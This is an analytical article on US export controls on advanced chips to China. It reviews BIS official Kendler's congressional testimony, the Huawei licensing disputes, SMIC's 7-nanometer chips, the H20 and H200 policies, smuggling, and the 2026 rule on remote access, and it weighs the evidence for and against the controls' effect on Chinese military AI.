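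In May 2023 Reuters reported that BIS had prepared rules to revoke Huawei licenses, even for less sensitive technology. The administration had reportedly held back export controls and other measures to limit the damage to relations with China after a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States. Senator Bill Hagerty, a Tennessee Republican, asked Kendler about this on May 31. She replied that "we do not have a draft rule in place at this time", according to *Hagerty Asks Why Biden Administration is Delaying Expanded Export Controls on Huawei* (Office of Senator Bill Hagerty, 2023). He then asked whether anyone in the government had told her to back off. "We are working closely, and we are under deep analysis of this issue," she said.

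Hagerty's office, which is hardly neutral, called this a dodge. That seems fair based on her quoted words. Her first answer leaves open the possibility that BIS had written a draft and dropped it, and in her second she did not say whether she had received such guidance.

Mike Gallagher, the Wisconsin Republican who chaired the House Select Committee on China, pressed the same point on July 20. In his opening remarks, Gallagher (2023) called the October 2022 chip controls "historic". But he said newer measures were stuck in "interagency purgatory" and that he believed the administration had sacrificed new Huawei controls to ease tensions with Beijing. He asked Kendler to request a vote on denying Huawei all US technology, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Call for More China, Huawei Controls* (2023).

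Kendler replied that BIS was very clear about Huawei and that "absolutely no advanced technology is permitted under our regulations". She added that the October 2022 chip rule might be even more effective than a measure against one company, because it covered the whole country. This is a good argument about AI chips, since Huawei could not get around a countrywide limit by buying through another Chinese company. But it does not apply to the less advanced sales, which Gallagher also wanted to stop.

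Kendler's statement about advanced technology is true only if "advanced" means above the thresholds Estevez had described. A supplier could still get a license for a 4G part, and people can disagree about whether such a part is advanced. She also did not address what Huawei could obtain from Chinese factories, which became a public issue later in 2023 when Huawei released a phone with a Chinese-made chip.

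At the July hearing, the Defense Department's Ely Ratner said the administration was still waiting for information about the costs of wider Huawei controls. The decision was still open, and he did not cite diplomacy as the reason. A State Department official had denied that week that the agency had delayed any measures. Hagerty and Gallagher were right that the tightening was slow, but the evidence that diplomacy slowed it is mainly the Reuters report and Kendler's failure to deny it.

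BIS tightened its policy somewhat in 2024. In July it disclosed that it had revoked eight Huawei licenses since January. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Releases Licensing Data, Says It Revoked 8 Huawei-Related Licenses This Year* (2024) noted that BIS did not name the suppliers. The revocations make Kendler's answer of the previous July look less reassuring, unless the items were too basic to count as advanced. BIS still reviewed Huawei applications under the case-by-case policy set in 2019 and 2020, so Gallagher had not gotten the complete cutoff he wanted.

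### Mast's hearings and the fentanyl deal

At the February 2023 hearing, Brian Mast, a Florida Republican who chaired the House Foreign Affairs oversight subcommittee, asked whether senior State Department officials could hold up an Entity List addition after the interagency committee had approved it. Estevez said that he knew of no approved additions awaiting publication, and that only about 1% of discussions about licenses or listings reached assistant secretaries. His answer does not rule out that officials delayed some cases before a vote.

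Mast held a hearing on BIS in May without inviting the bureau. He said at the hearing that China was using American technology to build weapons "to sink our carriers, to kill our troops", WTTL reported. In December he questioned Kendler and Axelrod, who ran enforcement. He told Kendler, "Don't try to bullshit a bullshitter," according to WTTL's *House Panel Grills BIS Leaders*.

That hearing was mostly about an institute of forensic science under China's Ministry of Public Security. The United States had agreed to take it off the Entity List in a November 2023 deal between Presidents Biden and Xi. In return, China was to act against companies selling the chemicals that Mexican producers use to make fentanyl, according to the Coalition for Prosperous America's *China’s Offer To Fight Fentanyl Market Dubious, House Foreign Affairs Chair Says*. Mast said the institute was responsible for human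 rights abuses against the Uyghurs.

This deal is better evidence for Gallagher's general charge than anything about Huawei, because the government traded a restriction for something it wanted from Beijing. The government has a legal defense, since the Entity List serves foreign policy as well as security, and reducing the supply of fentanyl is a foreign policy aim. But the deal weakens any claim that BIS's restrictions on China were separate from bargaining with China. It did not involve the chip limits, which a lawmaker who disliked the deal could still have supported.

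### Budget, staff and old computers

At the February 2023 hearing, Meeks told McCaul that BIS might need more resources for everything Congress was asking it to do. Kendler made this case in detail to the Senate Banking Committee in July 2024. Congress had kept BIS's budget at $191 million in fiscal 2023 and 2024, and its enforcement arm had only 150 agents.

She said that BIS was processing more than 42,000 licenses a year, up from just under 26,000 in 2013. She described applications as having "nearly doubled", though the increase was a little over 60%. The value of exports under BIS licenses grew faster, rising by about 222% over the decade, while total US exports rose by about 28%.

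Kendler's staff handled applications on a system from 2006, and the enforcement side used one from 2008. BIS said it had extracted its licensing data largely by hand because the systems did not communicate well, and that this could have introduced some inconsistencies. Kendler wanted modern systems that would let licensing officers use more government and commercial data and help BIS trace where goods went after the first sale. She also asked for technical experts and for money to work with allies.

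Meanwhile, she reorganized her office. A new principal deputy oversaw two deputy assistant secretaries, one for licensing and outreach to exporters and one for technology and industry analysis. The second deputy's group had work that included identifying new technologies to control and checking whether existing controls worked. She also created an International Policy Office to work with individual countries and smaller groups of countries, which fit her view that the existing international regimes were no longer enough.

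She also tried to reduce the workload. In April 2024 BIS removed nearly all its remaining list-based license requirements for Australia and the United Kingdom, which had covered licenses worth up to $7.5 billion a year. That gave officials more time for riskier exports.

Members of Congress who wanted BIS to be much stricter were asking a lot of an agency whose budget they had not increased. More money could have helped BIS combat smuggling and speed up license reviews, but it would not have changed the Huawei policy, which the administration could have tightened at any time. Members of the US-China Business Council were still complaining about slow reviews in 2026.

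## What the evidence says about her claims

The licensing figures can't show whether the chip controls worked. Kendler said more specifically that the controls were already holding back Chinese chipmaking, that the October 2023 revision would deal with workarounds, and that keeping chips from China would limit its military's AI.

### SMIC, SMEE and the Huawei phone

In May 2023 Kendler told the Senate that BIS's actions "already are having an impact" and gave two examples. The foundry SMIC had removed 14-nanometer production from the services listed on its website. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's only maker of chip lithography machines, had made no major advance beyond 90 nanometers. These figures name generations of chip technology, and a lower number means a newer generation.

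Neither the SMIC example nor the SMEE example was strong evidence, even at the time. SMIC had a good reason to stop advertising 14-nanometer production, because BIS required a license for anything sent to a factory that made such chips. TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, had already reported in July 2022 that SMIC was making 7-nanometer chips for bitcoin mining. SMEE was behind before BIS put it on the Entity List in December 2022, and Kendler said only that the listing had added to its difficulties. SMIC could also use lithography machines it had already imported.

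In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a new processor. SMIC had made it with a 7-nanometer process, according to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*. House committee chairs wrote to Estevez that this suggested a violation, since so much chipmaking depends on US technology. In the letter, published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023), they said they were "extremely troubled and perplexed" by BIS's inability to write and enforce effective rules. Estevez later told McCaul that SMIC had "potentially" broken US law, according to AJOT's *SMIC ‘Potentially’ Broke Law If It Made Huawei Chip, US Says*.

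In December 2023 Kendler repeated both examples word for word in her written statement. By then the SMIC example was misleading, because it implied that SMIC was retreating from 14 nanometers when it was supplying more advanced chips. She did address the phone in her spoken answers. *US officials doubt China's SMIC foundry can produce enough 7nm chips*, published by Tom's Hardware, quoted her as saying that the chip performed worse than what Huawei had "years ago", and that its yield (the share of chips that work) might be too low for the phone's market. Her July 2024 statement mentions neither SMIC nor SMEE.

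She was right that yield matters, and it matters even more for AI chips because they are much bigger. If defects fall at random, a chip *k* times as large has a yield of:

*yield of large chip = (yield of small chip)^k*

Suppose 80% of phone chips measuring 100 square millimeters work. For an AI chip of 800 square millimeters, the yield would be 0.8^8, or about 17%. Designers can improve on this by switching off faulty parts of a chip, but larger chips still tend to have lower yields. The phone showed that SMIC could make 7-nanometer chips in commercial quantities, but not that it could make large numbers of AI chips at a reasonable cost.

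Kendler's comparison with Huawei's older chips was also fair. Huawei's phones had used 5-nanometer chips from Taiwan until BIS cut off that supply in 2020. But BIS did so under a rule it adopted before she took office, so Huawei's setback is weak evidence about the effect of the October 2022 controls.

Later evidence supports her general claim better than her examples did. Jeffrey Kessler, who succeeded Estevez, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. SemiAnalysis put the number several times higher, partly because Huawei had stockpiled parts made in Taiwan. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and expected the gap to grow. The council was arguing for keeping the controls, but China's own behavior also supports Kendler's claim. According to the Congressional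 Research Service, China's government was reportedly pressing Washington to relax controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, which BIS had restricted in 2024 while Kendler was in office. China would have little reason to ask for this if the restriction were not hurting it.

### The H20 and smuggling

In the same December 2023 statement, Kendler said that the new performance density limit was "designed to preempt future workarounds". Nvidia had announced the H20, its next chip for China, the month before.

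Nvidia reported $4.6 billion in legal H20 sales for the quarter that ended in April 2025, all made before the government began requiring a license for the chip. In August 2025 BIS approved sales again, on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds.

The limits had some effect despite the H20. The chip's processing performance of 2,368 is only about 15% of the H100's (989 × 16 = 15,824), which is a big handicap for training large models. The density limit also did what BIS designed it to do, but Nvidia made the H20 attractive by giving it fast memory and links.

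Performance limits do not prevent smuggling. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The wide range makes the median very uncertain, but 140,000 chips would be enough for several large AI data centers.

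At a July 2024 hearing, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, told Kendler that BIS was not doing enough to shut down the networks selling Nvidia chips to China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China's Evasion of Chip Controls Is 'Disturbing,' Senator Says* (2024). In her statement for the hearing, Kendler described China's efforts to get around the controls as "vast and aggressive" and said that many of the October 2023 changes were a response to them.

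### Did foreign subsidiaries still need a license?

Kendler also told the House that the October 2023 rules would stop Chinese companies from buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries. In 2026 it emerged that some sellers might have thought this restriction no longer applied.

The confusion came from two decisions. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips and moved the subsidiary requirement for the most powerful chips into that system. In May 2025, under President Trump, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements. It did not say whether this also applied to the older subsidiary requirement, which was now in the same section.

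The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered a year later in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which said the requirement had applied since November 2023. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explained that BIS's policy of not enforcing the Diffusion Rule covered only sales that did not involve companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country.

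Critics called it a loophole. FDD (2026), a think tank that favors a hard line on China, pointed out that chip orders to Southeast Asia, where many Chinese subsidiaries are based, had surged over the previous year. This is weak evidence, though, because other companies were building data centers there too. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026) said it was unclear how many chips had gone through. Tolomia's *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (2026) summarized a Reuters report in which one unnamed person in the supply chain put the number in the hundreds of thousands.

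Nvidia said the guidance changed nothing for the company, because BIS had already told it about the requirement in a letter. That makes large direct sales by Nvidia less likely. But server makers and resellers may not have received a letter, just as server makers didn't in 2022.

Kendler's 2023 rule seems to have been clear on this point until BIS, her own bureau, moved the requirement and made it easier to overlook. The next administration then left sellers uncertain about it for a year. The guidance also let data centers keep using the chips they already had.

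### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese company can use a chip without owning it by renting time on one in a Malaysian data center and sending its work over the internet. The controls on chips did not cover this service. BIS had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power this way was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

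Kendler knew about this gap, since BIS had asked for comments on cloud computing when it issued the October 2023 chip rule. The Diffusion Rule would have restricted cloud access, but the Trump administration dropped that rule before enforcing it. BIS issued a rule on remote access in November 2026. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) said the new rule would stop companies from getting around the controls through data centers in third countries. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is unusual for a BIS rule.

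The rule took effect on November 19. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. The line is a combined processing performance of 12 million:

*12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 = about 758 H100 chips*

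The equivalent for the A100 is about 2,400 chips. Data centers that share work as one system count as one, and a data center that later starts serving Chinese customers may also need a license. Data centers already above the threshold have 90 days to get a license.

The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it describes as having a higher risk of diversion. Stan (2026) reported in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the exporters file monthly reports. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt from the limits on remote access. The rule tightens checks on foundries as well. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, had complained in May that foundries no longer had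 to look closely enough for Chinese shell companies among their customers.

It is too early to know whether any of this works, since the 90 days run until February 2027. But the rule is fairly good evidence that the October 2023 revision had not closed the main workarounds, because for three years afterward Chinese companies could still legally rent chips they were barred from buying.

### Chips and military AI

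Kendler told the Senate Banking Committee in July 2024 that the controls aimed to impede AI systems used for developing advanced weapons, malicious cyber activity and other military and intelligence work. Her whole case depends on whether they do, and there is very little public evidence about that. A proper test would compare what the Chinese military's AI can do now with what it could have done with more American chips, but its current abilities are mostly secret and any estimate of the alternative is a guess.

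Commercial models are easier to compare. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on December 3 the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. That small gap doesn't show that the controls failed, because without them Chinese models might have been level with American ones, or ahead. Chinese developers also never had to work without American chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800, which was legal under the 2022 rule. Benchmarks also don't measure how many copies of a model its owner can run, which a shortage of chips may affect more than the quality of the model's answers.

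Copying makes the gap even harder to interpret. Chinese developers have used distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. An unnamed US official told Reuters in November 2026 that Washington considered this the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, chip controls could be working well even though the gap is small. But that does little to support Kendler's argument, because China's military can use a model regardless of how its developers caught up. If copying stopped and the gap grew, that would not prove that chip controls were the cause either, because talent, data and research ideas also affect the gap.

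Limiting China's overall chip supply also would not necessarily limit its military's use of chips. Kendler argued that China's government can make companies help the military. If so, the military could get chips before anyone else, and a shortage would affect online shops and chatbots long before it affected a weapons laboratory. Some of the uses she listed, such as radar and jamming, probably need far less computing power than a leading chatbot. The controls are more likely to matter where the military needs the best general models or needs to run many copies at once, for example to analyze intelligence or find software flaws. That is a plausible case for the controls, but it is narrower than the one she made.

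### The H200 and the 21,000 limit

The Trump administration has since decided that China can have some chips far above Kendler's limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of applications for chips with total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.

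The new figure of 21,000 is more than four times the 4,800 limit that Kendler defended, but it doesn't replace that limit. Chips above 4,800 still need a license, though officials now start from a refusal only when a chip scores 21,000 or more. Nvidia's H200, the main chip the rule was meant for, scores about 15,800, nearly seven times as much as the H20. A fixed limit gets stricter as chips improve, so some increase by 2026 could have been consistent with Kendler's policy. But an increase this large is hard to explain that way, because the H200 has the same computing power as the H100, which BIS set out to block in 2022.

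The exporter must certify that American customers will not face delays, and that it will send China and Macau no more than half as many of the chips as it ships to US customers. An independent US laboratory must test the chips, the buyer must screen remote users, and the sale must comply with the controls on military users. This last condition assumes that exporters and officials can tell civilian buyers from military ones in China, which Kendler said they could not reliably do.

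BIS said that the change would secure the national security benefits of US leadership in AI, and that the conditions would keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's. Supporters of looser controls also argue that sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology and give them less reason to develop their own. The government also earns money, since chips entering the United States for the required testing would presumably face a 25% tariff, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

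Critics reply that China is short of good AI chips and that American companies would fill the gap. China already has a policy of self-reliance, so it may be just as determined to replace American chips even if it can buy them. When the US government approved H20 sales to China, some former officials also objected to trading security restrictions for revenue or trade concessions. The critics seem to have the stronger argument about dependence, because Chinese developers can use American chips now and switch when domestic ones are good enough.

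So far the policy has produced limited sales. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in its latest quarter. That is about half of what it earned from the H20 in early 2025. On November 17 Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and interim chief executive, said the company would no longer ship these products to China and had left them out of its forecast. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) identified them as H200s. Nvidia stopped even though it had US approval, so American licensing was no longer the only limit on the trade.
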